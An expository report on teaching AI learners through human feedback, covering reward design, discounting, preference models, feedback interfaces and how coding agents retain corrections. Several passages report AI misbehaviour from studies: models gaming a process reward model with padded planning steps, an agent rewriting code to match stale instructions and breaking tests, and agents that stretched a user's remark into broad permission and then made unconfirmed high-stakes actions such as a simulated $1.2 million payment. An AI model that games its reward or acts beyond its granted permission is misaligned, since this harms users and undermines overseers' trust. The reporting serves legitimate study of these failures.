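Developers sometimes train language models with a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a written solution. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on mathematical solutions whose steps people had marked as right or wrong. They then used its scores to train other models by reinforcement learning. When they valued each step by the sum of the scores that followed, training collapsed almost at once. The models learned to write the opening "thinking" steps, which scored well, without solving the problem.

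Suppose three planning steps score +0.5 each and two wrong calculations score −0.6 each. From the first step onward, the scores add up to 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, so the failed solution still reinforces the planning. The learner would score 1.5 if it stopped before the calculations, and more if it added further planning steps.

Cheng and colleagues instead valued a step by the lowest score from that point on. The first planning step is then worth −0.6, and padding a solution with extra planning brings no extra reward. With this change, their models needed about 30% of the training steps to match models trained on checked final answers. But a solution that stops after planning would still score +0.5, which may be why adding checked answers for a tenth of the training helped further.

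This failure has the same cause as the one in the maze, even though no person was watching. The step scores were judgements of individual steps, but the algorithm treated them as rewards to accumulate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a related warning that if the scorer rewards steps that merely look plausible, the model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

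### Four tiles and a door

Knox and Stone varied γ in a task where the teacher could simply praise progress. Chuang and colleagues chose a task where the teacher first has to lead the learner the wrong way. A virtual dog stands on the rightmost of four tiles, next to the door of its house, and the teacher must get it to plan to go right from every tile. The dog can learn about the other three tiles only by visiting them, so she has to coax it left, away from the door, before teaching it to go right.

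The researchers recruited 791 people and analysed data from 749. Each person had to pass a quiz on the instructions, then trained three dogs for up to 40 steps each, giving feedback with a slider that ran from −1 to 1. A "brain scanner" showed the dog's current preferences and its plan for each tile. For about half the participants, it also previewed how the feedback would change both as the person moved the slider.

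Four kinds of dog used Q-learning with α at 0.9 and different values of γ. Two others were action-signalling learners, one that added up the feedback for each action and one that averaged it. The table gives the percentage of dogs that people trained successfully and the average number of steps successful training took.

| Learner | Success with preview | Success without | Steps with preview | Steps without |
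|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0 | 51.3% | 47.4% | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.1 | 47.1% | 46.5% | 21.3 | 22.5 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.45 | 36.9% | 35.2% | 21.5 | 23.8 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.9 | 21.9% | 24.6% | 22.0 | 25.2 |
| Adds up feedback | 30.1% | 33.3% | 20.6 | 24.3 |
| Averages feedback | 26.7% | 26.3% | 21.8 | 21.2 |

An ideal teacher trained in simulation always succeeded, taking 11 steps on average. It used the smallest rewards and punishments that would move the dog left, so there was little to undo on the way back.

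People did much worse than that, but they must have been adjusting their feedback as the dog learned. When Chuang and colleagues shuffled the order in which each person had given feedback for each action, and trained 1,000 simulated dogs per person on the shuffled feedback, none learned the task.

The comparison with the ideal teacher is a little unfair to the human teachers. The researchers discarded every dog that learned in fewer than 11 steps, about 9% of the total, reasoning that their teachers had been lucky or had misunderstood the goal. But the ideal teacher averaged 11 steps, so some of its own runs must have been shorter. The rule probably removed some real successes and made people look slower.

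The preview made no significant difference to success and only slightly reduced the number of steps. This complicates the researchers' explanation that people do best with a dog they can predict and control from one step to the next. People with the preview could see when a scolding was about to make an action more attractive and could move the slider further, yet at γ = 0.9 they still failed with nearly four dogs in five. They may have lacked a plan for the detour, or the slider may not have gone far enough. The experiment tested only one display, and people without the preview could already see a lot, so the result is weak evidence about other ways of showing what a learner knows.

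### Why two short-sighted learners were hard to teach

The action-signalling dogs ignore future reward, as a Q-learner with γ at 0 does. If only short-sightedness mattered, people should have taught them about equally well, but they succeeded with only 26% to 33% of them.

The dogs differ in how quickly they unlearn a lesson. Suppose a teacher has rewarded an action five times with +1 and now wants to reverse the lesson with punishments of −1. The table shows how many punishments she needs to bring the action's estimate below 0, the estimate for an untried action.

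| Short-sighted learner (γ = 0) | After 5 rewards | After 20 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| α = 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| α = 0.1 | 4 | 6 |
| Adds up or averages feedback | 6 | 21 |

After five rewards, a dog that adds up feedback has a total of 5, so it takes six punishments to reach −1. A dog that uses a learning rate α of 0.9 has an estimate of almost exactly 1, and a single punishment lowers it to about −0.8. This faster change is a large advantage when the teacher has to undo what she has taught within 40 steps.

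Averaging feedback is the same as Q-learning with γ = 0 and a learning rate of 1 for the first piece of feedback about an action, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. So the rows for the averaging dog and the Q-learner with γ = 0 differ only in learning rate. Success falls from 51.3% for the averaging dog to 26.7% for the Q-learner with the preview, and from 47.4% to 26.3% without it. These drops are nearly as large as those from γ = 0 to γ = 0.9.

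Shrinking the learning rate over time is standard practice because it lets a program settle on accurate estimates when its environment stays the same. But a teacher changes that environment by leading the dog left and then right, or by raising their standards.

This also explains why the results seem to contradict those of Ho and colleagues, whose participants taught action-signalling dogs more successfully than reward-maximising ones. Fido started at the far end of the path, so his teacher could praise correct steps from the beginning and never had to contradict earlier feedback, which suits learners that accumulate evidence.

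### What "equally teachable" leaves out

Chuang and colleagues didn't vary α among the Q-learners. They argue in a 2021 version of the study that they didn't need to, because the learning rate doesn't affect teaching. They prove this for action-signalling learners that add up feedback, where a different rate multiplies every total by the same amount. They say that Q-learners behave similarly, but the table above contains a counterexample. After five rewards and one punishment, a Q-learner with α at 0.1 still prefers the action, while one with α at 0.9 no longer does.

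The 2021 version analyses data from 305 people and again finds that teaching gets more efficient as γ falls. Some of these people may also be in the earlier version, whose matching groups without the preview were close to the same size, so this may not be a replication.

Their theorem that an ideal teacher can teach all these learners equally fast is sound, but that teacher knows the update rule and can give a reward of any size. In the proof, whenever one teacher changes an action's rank in her learner's table, a teacher with a different learner can make the same change by choosing a reward of the right size. A single punishment of −6 would reverse the behavior of the dog that had added up five rewards, but the slider stopped at −1, as most real interfaces do.

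Some of the difference in people's success may therefore come from the slider. A designer could test this by widening the scale or by having a simulated ideal teacher use the same slider as people.

### Choose the settings

The easiest learner to steer in these experiments was short-sighted and learned fast, but these qualities also make it vulnerable to mistaken feedback. With γ at 0, α at 0.9 and feedback of +1 or −1, the latest piece of feedback outweighs everything before it. At the error rate in Loftin and colleagues' first two studies, about one in twelve of its lessons would be wrong at any moment. A learner with α at 0.3 would keep a lesson after an isolated mistake, and two punishments would still reverse it.

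Less reliable signals call for more caution. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes robots that learned partly from people's brain activity, recorded with electrodes on the scalp. The robots learned only gradually when this signal had a weight of 0.1 and did best at 0.7. According to the paper, the benefit of a high weight depends on a reliable signal, and it suggests starting with a low weight and raising it as learning progresses. Choosing this weight, like choosing a learning rate, means deciding how far to trust one piece of feedback.

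A short-sighted learner also can't plan from a goal. Its teacher has to give feedback on every situation it might meet, and if someone moves the furniture, the teacher has to teach the new route from scratch. That's tolerable for a robot with a few dozen situations to learn, but not for one that has to find its way around a hospital.

To choose the discount factor γ, the designer can fit a model of each pilot participant's feedback and compute the best behaviour at several values of γ, as Knox and Stone did for mountain car. She should set γ well below the lowest value at which any participant's learner starts to loop. If the task needs more foresight than that allows, she can make it continuing, as long as the learner has a good map and the correct route earns the most reward per step. She can also use a high γ for rewards that the machine measures itself and a γ of 0 for the teacher's feedback.

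Designers have less guidance on choosing the discount factor γ when people compare behaviours instead of scoring them. They may need γ both to infer rewards from the comparisons and to train the agent on those rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) suggests matching the person's own discounting in both steps, though it calls this advice speculative. Nobody can observe that discounting, and the formula assumes a constant factor per step, which people don't generally use.

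To set α, she can replay the pilot log at several learning rates. The rate is too high if the learner abandons a well-established action after one stray scolding, and too low if people have to scold the same action four or five times before the learner drops it. If an action becomes more frequent after a scolding, that suggests a problem with γ, which changing α won't fix.

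## Choose between ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and language

The learning rules in the previous sections take only praise and scolding as input, which limits what the teacher can express. If a household robot puts the mugs on the wrong shelf, she can scold it, but she can't praise it for choosing the right shelf until it happens to do so. She could teach it faster by putting a mug away herself, redirecting the robot's arm, picking the better of two attempts, or saying "mugs go above the kettle". Some of these methods take much more effort than others, and an algorithm can misinterpret any of them.

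### Five forms of feedback

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts the established methods into five types, which are the rows of this table.

| Form | What it conveys | What it costs the teacher | A common misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, such as praise or 7 out of 10 | How good one piece of behaviour was | A click or a word | Her standards have changed, but the learner thinks its behaviour has |
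| Comparison | Which attempt is better, but not whether either is good | Little per answer, but often hundreds of answers | The learner assumes the wrong reason for her choice |
| Correction | What should have been different this time | She has to think of something better | The learner applies a one-off fix everywhere, or forgets it |
| Demonstration | A whole way of doing the task | Skill and concentration | The learner copies her slips |
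| Description, such as a rule | What matters across many situations | Finding the right words | The learner applies the rule too widely |

Metz and colleagues describe each type of feedback along nine dimensions. The three that concern the teacher are whether she intends to evaluate, instruct or describe, or has no intention at all; whether her signal is explicit, like a button press, or implicit, like a frown; and whether she volunteers the feedback or answers a request. The three that concern the interface are whether she judges one thing or relates several; whether she comments on an instance, a feature or her own circumstances ("my eyesight is bad"); and whether she has seen the behaviour or only imagined it. The three that concern the model are how long a stretch of behaviour the feedback covers, how many options she had, and whether the learner has any other source of reward.

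These distinctions affect how strong a signal is as evidence. A chatbot user who presses thumbs-up unprompted probably feels strongly about the answer, so Metz and colleagues recommend considering how often she uses the button. The same click in reply to a pop-up is weaker evidence that she feels strongly.

Metz and colleagues also list seven qualities of good feedback, which are expressiveness, ease, definiteness, independence from context, precision, lack of bias and informativeness. Expressiveness and ease often conflict, because the most expressive forms of feedback also take the most effort. They expect people to find instructions and descriptions more expressive when the agent is unskilled or the teacher is an expert. In the salad-making study, teachers tended to respond to errors with instructions, which fits the prediction about unskilled agents.

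In theory, comparisons can convey the most about what a teacher values. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a full set of comparisons leaves fewer possible reward functions than demonstrations or corrections do. An ideal demonstration shows only that one route is at least as good as the others from the same starting point, whereas a teacher can compare any two routes. But the proof applies to a teacher with unlimited time. Designers usually care more about what an agent can learn in half an hour, and a single demonstration of the best of 100 routes implies 99 comparisons.

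### What a comparison assumes

People who agree on a goal can still use a ten-point scale very differently, as the Set players' teachers did. Asking "which is better?" avoids that problem, but the algorithm then needs a preference model to explain the answers. The usual formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(f(A) − f(B))))

Here A and B are short clips of behaviour, and f gives each clip a number. The formula predicts a 50% chance that the teacher picks A if the numbers are equal, and a 73% chance if A's number is higher by 1. The algorithm searches for the reward function that makes the teacher's actual answers most likely.

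Most RLHF research takes f to be the sum of the rewards in the clip. The alternative in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* is negative *regret*, where regret is how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

V is the best total reward available from a given position onward.

Suppose every step costs a robot 1 point and the goal is five steps away, so V(start) is −5. In clip A, the robot takes two steps towards the goal. In clip B, it takes two steps away. The rewards in both clips sum to −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose A half the time. But A ends three steps from the goal and B ends seven steps from it:

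regret of A = −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0

regret of B = −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4

The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 98%, and almost anyone watching the clips would in fact choose A.

The two models can also make opposite predictions. In another example from the paper, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another avoids a likely crash but gets scraped. The scrape lowers the second car's score, so the summed-reward model predicts a preference for the car that is about to crash.

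Comparisons based on summed reward can also bring back the positive reward cycle. In the robot's task, all clips of equal length that stop short of the goal have the same sum. A teacher who judged them by their sums would have no preference between them, and she would give the same answers if every step earned +1. An agent trained on that reward would avoid the goal for ever, because reaching it would end the reward. The paper proves that unlimited comparisons made by regret are enough to recover a reward function with the same best behaviour. It also proves that summed reward offers no such guarantee in several situations, including tasks where attempts can differ in length.

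These proofs concern ideal teachers, so the researchers also collected people's comparisons in a grid world. The regret model predicted people's choices better, and agents trained on the rewards inferred with it behaved more as people wanted. This fits with people scolding the "alright" virtual dog, which they seemed to judge partly against the best route.

The human data don't establish that people judge clips exactly by regret. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) points out that every action in that grid world had a predictable result. In such a world, regret is indistinguishable from a model in which people judge how much a clip improved the agent's prospects. The two models differ when luck is involved. For example, buying a winning lottery ticket is a poor decision with an excellent result, and the grid-world data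 can't show whether people would respond to the decision or the result. The regret model also assumes that teachers recognise good decisions, which is less likely when they are judging work outside their expertise.

Regret is also harder to compute, because the algorithm has to work out the best possible behaviour again each time it updates its estimate of the rewards. This extra computation is often unnecessary for chatbots. People usually compare single replies from them, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the differences between preference models mostly disappear in that case. The differences matter more when people compare two long attempts by an agent. A designer can also train people to follow the preference model that the algorithm assumes.

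### Comparing groups

Pairwise comparison is slow. Teaching a simulated robot to walk forward has taken more than 700 comparisons. The teacher also usually can't choose which clips she sees. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces an interface that shows all the current clips in a circular chart, with similar behaviours next to each other. The teacher selects two groups, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better.

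If one group has six clips and the other has four, the system turns her answer into six pairs, using every clip at least once. When the researchers used all 24 possible pairs instead, the resulting policies often got stuck on poor solutions.

Ten people who used reinforcement learning in their work trained a simulated hopping robot with both interfaces, spending 21 minutes giving feedback on each.

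| Measure | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the trained policy | 648 | 1043 |
| Preferences that were wrong | 12.8% | 10.8% |

Participants also produced 86.7% more preferences with groups, and seven of the ten trained a better policy that way. Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim that the difference in reward is statistically significant, given how few people took part. The participants applied a stated rule (move right, with height as the tie-breaker), so the study measured how quickly and accurately experts could label clips. It didn't test whether groups help ordinary people express their own tastes.

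Simulations suggest that the choice of comparisons matters as well as the number. When Kompatscher and colleagues gave simulated teachers the same number of preferences with each method, groups chosen by the algorithm produced worse policies than ordinary pairs. Groups chosen to cover the whole range from bad to good behaviour produced the best policies, although their lead over pairs was not statistically significant. One reason is that a robot learns little from obvious comparisons alone. If a teacher says only that standing is better than lying down, the robot learns to stand still, so she also needs to say that crawling forward is better than lying still. The simulated teacher had an unfair advantage, however, because it used the true rewards to choose groups.

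Participants found pairs easier to use than the group interface, and the person who trained the best policy described the group interface as more mentally demanding. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend the group interface for concentrated, well-trained users and fewer than 200 clips at a time.

### Demonstrations with words

Someone who can do a task can demonstrate it, but the demonstration is more useful if they are trying to teach. In two experiments, Ho, Littman and colleagues found in *Showing versus Doing* that people behaved differently when teaching a task than when simply performing it. Standard algorithms that infer a reward function from behaviour learned better from the people who were teaching, even though nobody had designed those algorithms with teaching in mind. Recordings of ordinary work are easier to collect but less informative, so a designer who records demonstrations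 should tell people that an agent will learn from what they do.

Many people can't demonstrate a task well, particularly with an unfamiliar controller, but they may still be able to say what matters. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) combines instructions with demonstrations to let people teach a car in a racing game. A person might type "slow down before turns". A language model then writes a small program that links features of the track, such as the sharpness of the next corner, to the steering, accelerator and brake. The person's driving sets the numbers in that program, including how much to slow down. Because the program contains only features that the instructions make relevant, it has less opportunity to learn from accidental details of the driving.

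The study had 34 participants, 29 of whom had little or no experience of developing AI. Half gave instructions and demonstrations. The other half gave only demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network. Everyone could test the car as often as they liked and decide when to stop.

The two groups' cars drove about equally fast on the track where people had taught them, with average speeds of 51.5 and 49.6. The people who gave instructions used 44% less demonstration data (5,455 against 9,699, presumably in time steps, which would mean about three and a half minutes of driving against six and a half). The benefit was larger when conditions changed. Cars trained with instructions were faster by 8.1 on new tracks, by 8.5 from awkward starting positions and by 11.0 when the researchers added random errors to the controls. All three differences were significant.

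Participants didn't expect this benefit. Those who had given instructions were not more confident than the others about how their car would do on new tracks, at least not by a statistically significant margin. A designer who tested the cars only on the training track would have missed the benefit too.

One group in the comparison had both instructions and a different kind of policy. To separate the two effects, Zhu and colleagues retrained the cars on the same demonstrations in two other ways. In one, the language model wrote the program without seeing the instructions. In the other, it used the instructions only to pick features for an ordinary neural network. Both did worse, so the result seems to depend on using people's instructions to structure the policy.

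InterPReT uses a teacher's words only to interpret her demonstrations, so she can't use words to overrule them. If she says "go fast" while driving slowly, the car learns that "fast" means her speed. It can't act on "go faster than I did". A teacher who knows she drives poorly therefore can't tell the car which parts of her driving to ignore, though she may reasonably think that saying "go fast" told it to ignore her speed.

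People can also combine spoken explanation with physical demonstration. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) describes a system that 20 people taught by acting out an activity and talking through it. The system explained what it had learned in the same way, and people could then correct it. One round of corrections, which was all that 16 of them had time for, made the learned programs 16.7% more complete on average. Correctness rose by 6.9%, but that gain wasn't statistically significant. Nineteen of the 20 found the system easy to teach, even though the programs it learned still contained errors.

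### Teaching a language-model agent

People teach coding agents, which are language models that edit and run software, almost entirely in words. A developer can write instructions in a file that the agent reads before starting work, correct the agent in conversation, or rely on it to remember what she said last time. These methods don't normally change the underlying model, so a lesson lasts only if the agent receives it again and acts on it.

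Written instructions work fairly well but not reliably. Voria et al. (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared instruction files from 268 software projects with 6,541 changes that agents made to the code. The agents often complied, but compliance varied by agent and type of instruction.

Agents can also follow written instructions too closely. An out-of-date instruction file may describe how a project used to work and so conflict with its current code. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), two agents followed the existing code in only about 4% of such conflicts. One of them, Codex CLI, rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised the share of choices that matched the code to 91.4% and stopped the rewriting. The agents evidently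 could follow the code but hadn't been told which source took priority.

The wording of a correction also matters. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in a model's answers and generated short user replies. Gemini 3 Flash dealt with 81.7% of the errors without feedback, 84.9% after a blunt "wrong", and 90.9% when the reply pointed to the problem without giving the answer. On one of the four kinds of material, the model did worse after a bare "wrong" than with no feedback. These results are for one model and artificial users, but they suggest that an interface should ask "what's wrong with it?" after a thumbs-down.

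Some developer objections give an agent more information than others. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, distinguishes corrections, which supply missing information or a new direction, from rejections, which undo the agent's work, and failure reports, in which the developer says that something is broken. An agent can learn what to do next only from a correction, and even a correction may not be enough. In one session, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's repeated corrections.

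### Whether corrections last

Evidence from everyday use is discouraging. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer had to correct or push back against an agent. Only 9.33% of these episodes ended in a visible resolution, and in most of those the developer had to object explicitly. Problems also persisted from one session to the next in the same project. The true rate of recovery may be higher, because a developer who fixes the code herself leaves no trace in the conversation, but in those cases she has still not taught the agent.

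In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined why corrections don't last. They found 142 cases in two months of one person's conversations with coding agents where the agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction. From these they built 19 new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had cleaned up its temporary files. The table shows how often six models met the user's preferences, depending on the information they were given.

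| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules in plain language | 54.0% |
| All the rules in plain language | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with conditions for use, and a check on the work | 70.1% |

Even with every rule available to them, the agents failed to follow nearly half of the preferences that applied, so forgetting explains only part of the problem. Some acknowledged a correction or repeated it in their plan, then finished the task without following it.

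The TellOnce system turns each correction into a rule with a scope and any exceptions and, where possible, prepares a test of whether the agent has obeyed it. It leaves a rule inactive if its meaning is unclear. Zhou and colleagues tried the system with simulated users on two sets of tasks, using three models. It produced the fewest violations in all six combinations of model and task set, but violation rates varied widely. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna violated a preference in 34.7% of rounds with TellOnce and 73.6% with the next-best method, while Claude Haiku 4.5 violated one in 68.8% even with TellOnce. Testing whether an agent obeys a rule lets a designer notice when it hasn't learned a correction, but doesn't ensure that it will.

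### Whether corrections stay in their place

An agent can also apply a lesson for too long or too broadly. Mirsky and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that has to distinguish its user's lasting preferences from this week's constraints. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current agents make such distinctions when they write their own notes.

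In the main experiment, an agent did a small coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the job and wrote a note for future sessions. On a five-level scale of permission, 93% of the 599 notes gave more than the user's words had, by about two levels on average.

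The agents then acted on the notes in new, high-stakes situations where checking first would have revealed a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without asking in 81% of coding cases and 79% of everyday ones when it had a note, but almost never when it didn't. One agent sent a simulated payment run of $1.2 million to an unverified account.

Keeping the user's exact words reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. When the agents received a transcript of the original conversation, they still took unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of cases, depending on the model and the type of task. A designer also has to test what the agent does with its notes, not just read them, because Liang and colleagues found that a note's breadth didn't consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely.

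Agents also applied other reasonable requests where no one had asked them to. After a user complained that lenient feedback had let mistakes through, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote notes that led it to report flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. After a user asked for kindness following a bereavement or a lost job, models became more likely to prefer that user's weaker poem.

These experiments show that overgeneralisation can happen, but not how common it is. Liang and colleagues wrote the users' lines, loaded the notes automatically and chose later tasks where the old permission clearly didn't apply. Studies with real users are scarce and small. The preferences in the TellOnce diagnostic came from one person, and only four of seven participants completed the five-day pilot in *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* (2025). Nobody yet has good figures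 on how often an ordinary user's correction lasts for a month, or how often the agent applies it where she didn't want it.

An agent may store an instruction more broadly than the user meant it. Letting people see and edit what the agent has stored partly solves this. *MemoSync* (2026) compares a memory file that people can edit directly with a summary that they can change only by asking the agent. With an editable file, a user can replace "never ask for confirmation" with "don't ask before deleting to-do files", but only if she notices that the original note is too broad.

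### Teaching reasons as well as cases

Developers also need lessons to carry over to new situations when they train the model itself. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) compared ways of training older Claude models to behave well. Training directly on cases that resembled a test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is a different task. Training on documents that explained how Claude should act and why also helped.

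This is some evidence for teaching reasons, but it doesn't cleanly separate the effect of reasons from that of examples, because stories about AIs behaving well helped too. The narrow cases may have failed because they were so close to the test. It is still worth including the reason when teaching an agent by instruction. "Don't ask before deleting these files, because we have backups" can help the agent work out that the permission doesn't cover a payment. A designer would have to test whether agents use such reasons when they write or read their notes.

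### Choose a form for the task and the teacher

Comparisons are the natural choice when people can recognise good behaviour but can't produce it, as with a robot's backflip. The clips being compared should start from the same situation, and if they last more than a step or two, the designer should consider the regret model. Comparing clips in groups suits a few practised teachers with many clips to judge, but pairs are safer for members of the public who will give ten minutes.

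If people can do the task, a demonstration conveys more information per minute than ratings or comparisons. If they know what matters but demonstrate it clumsily, as when driving an unfamiliar car, the designer should let them add instructions in words. The designer should also tell them whether the agent can outperform their demonstration, because they will assume that an instruction like "go faster" works.

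Ratings and corrections are most useful once the learner is roughly competent. A rating is enough when the learner already has a good alternative to try. When it doesn't, the teacher needs a way to describe the problem or show a better action.

For a language-model agent, the designer should store each correction with the situation that prompted it, and check the agent's work against the correction where possible. The designer should also test each stored rule on a task where it shouldn't apply. Rules that let the agent skip a confirmation need the most caution, because an unnecessary question takes the user a few seconds, while the agent can't always undo what it does without asking.

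A pilot can settle many of the remaining choices. The designer can offer two or three forms of feedback at once, record each separately and see which one people use at each stage. Their choices will partly depend on which button is easiest to find, so she should rearrange the buttons halfway through.

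## Find out what teachers misunderstand about the learner

Teachers use any form of instruction according to what they think the learner knows and how they think it learns. A teacher who decides that a cleaning robot isn't learning may tell it to try something else just as its estimates start to improve. The difference between her beliefs and the way the learner works is a *mental model mismatch*. She might scold the robot in the same way whether she thought it was careless or broken, so the designer can rarely detect the mismatch from her feedback alone and has to ask her what she believes.

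### Four ways to ask

A designer can ask people to predict the learner's next action, think aloud while they watch it, explain afterwards how it works, or rate their confidence. These methods can give conflicting results. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people with no training in AI watch an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, people predicted which of four areas the agent would attack, then saw what it did. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

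Some participants also saw displays of what the agent was paying attention to and what rewards it expected. People who saw both displays described the agent better than people who saw neither. Yet on three of the 14 decisions, people who saw both made the worst predictions of any group, and people who saw neither made the best. On one of these decisions, a participant without displays predicted the right target by choosing the one with the lowest health, a simple rule that failed on other decisions. When the agent's choice was counter-intuitive, no group did better than guessing.

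Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tried out 30 tricky two-option questions, mostly about science, probability and logic, on 90 students. The students got 47% right, slightly worse than chance, but their average confidence was 64.3%. Confidence ratings are more useful alongside predictions, because a teacher who predicts wrongly may look more closely before she acts if she is unsure, but probably won't if she is certain.

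| Method | What the designer learns | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Whether the teacher's beliefs give right answers | A crude rule can be right for the wrong reason |
| Think aloud | What the teacher notices, and when | Beliefs that nothing in the recording brings to mind |
| Explain afterwards | The teacher's theory of the learner | Whether she can apply it, and anything she thought too obvious to mention |
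| Rate confidence | Which beliefs she would act on without checking | Whether those beliefs are true |

*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviews 88 studies of people's mental models of AI. In these studies, researchers' methods depended more on the type of system and the habits of their field than on a theory of what a mental model is. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about users because their methods differ. A designer can guard against this by asking users for a prediction, a confidence rating and a reason together.

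### What people think a learning robot is doing

Researchers have mostly inferred teachers' beliefs about the learner from the feedback they give. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) asked about these beliefs directly. Nine interviewees watched a Q-learning agent cross a frozen lake and said what they thought was going on in its "brain". Their 264 statements suggested four main themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned.

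People who watched short clips made about three times as many statements as those who watched full-length recordings. The word "brain" and the humanlike figure on the screen may have encouraged people to describe the agent as a person.

In a larger study, the researchers used robots instead and asked more neutral questions. The participants were the same 34 people whose teaching plans were the basis for the TOSS framework, and they watched the same recordings of a cleaning robot and a medication-pushing robot. After each of six clips, they answered a question on each theme, giving 816 answers. The researchers sorted these into 16 kinds of inference.

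| Question | Kinds of answer |
|---|---|
| What is the robot trying to do? | Complete the task; do it well, for example quickly or safely; learn about its surroundings; nothing in particular |
| What does it know? | What the task requires; how to do it; what its surroundings are like; too little |
| How does it decide? | Without direction; from experience; by expected results; it doesn't |
| How does it learn? | By exploring; from feedback; by reasoning; it doesn't |

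Some people thought the cleaning robot had abilities it lacked. One thought it had "split the room into four quadrants", although it only kept a table of estimates and had no representation of quadrants. Everyone had read an introduction to reinforcement learning and a description of the rewards, but only eight statements mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning mechanisms.

People's beliefs changed as the robots improved, and by the last clips they almost never said that a robot lacked knowledge. They also noticed that the cleaning robot improved faster at first and the other robot improved faster later, which matched the robots' rewards. This doesn't show that people could see learning itself, because the researchers measured progress by reward, and someone who judged learning only by visible success would also have matched it.

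### Three ways to misread a struggling robot

Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, went back to the 816 answers to look for misconceptions about learning. They describe three patterns:

- People took exploration for aimlessness, or for a sign that the robot couldn't learn. One wrote, "The robot is not learning here at all."
- People overlooked gradual improvement, or expected it to come sooner. One thought the robot's knowledge "vanishes" when it made another mistake.
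- People thought the robot had its priorities wrong. One said that avoiding furniture was "clearly a primary goal", even when that left the robot stuck.

The paper illustrates these patterns with quotations but doesn't say how common they were. Some of the people it quotes were partly right. A Q-learner that starts with equal estimates does move at random at first, and it may well reach its goal by accident the first time. But they wrongly concluded that a robot moving at random can't be learning. A designer should therefore ask teachers whether the robot is choosing its moves and, separately, whether it is learning from them.

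### Why early learning doesn't show

Suppose a robot starts five steps from an exit and gets +1 for leaving and nothing for any other step. It uses the Q-learning rule from the beginning of the report, with α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose it walks straight to the exit every time. The table shows the value it estimates for stepping towards the exit from each tile.

| After attempt | 5 steps away (start) | 4 steps | 3 steps | 2 steps | 1 step |
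|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.97 |

On the first attempt, only the last step gains any value, because every earlier step gets no reward and leads to a tile with an estimate of 0. That value then moves back one tile per attempt. After four successes, the robot's estimates still don't favour any direction at the start. Its behaviour has improved only near the exit, which it will rarely reach by wandering.

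The robot can also learn from an attempt that fails. Suppose that on the third attempt it moves from three steps away to two steps away, then makes a random move into a vase, so it loses 1 point and the attempt ends. Its estimate for the good step rises from 0 to 0.10, and its estimate for the step into the vase falls from 0 to −0.5. A viewer sees the vase break but can't see that the estimates have changed.

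This example may also explain why a robot seems to care more about furniture than about the exit. It learns to avoid a vase as soon as it hits one, but the reward for leaving takes many attempts to affect its early steps. Once it does, the robot can suddenly follow the whole route. This is similar to how Sophie's teachers described her learning in stages.

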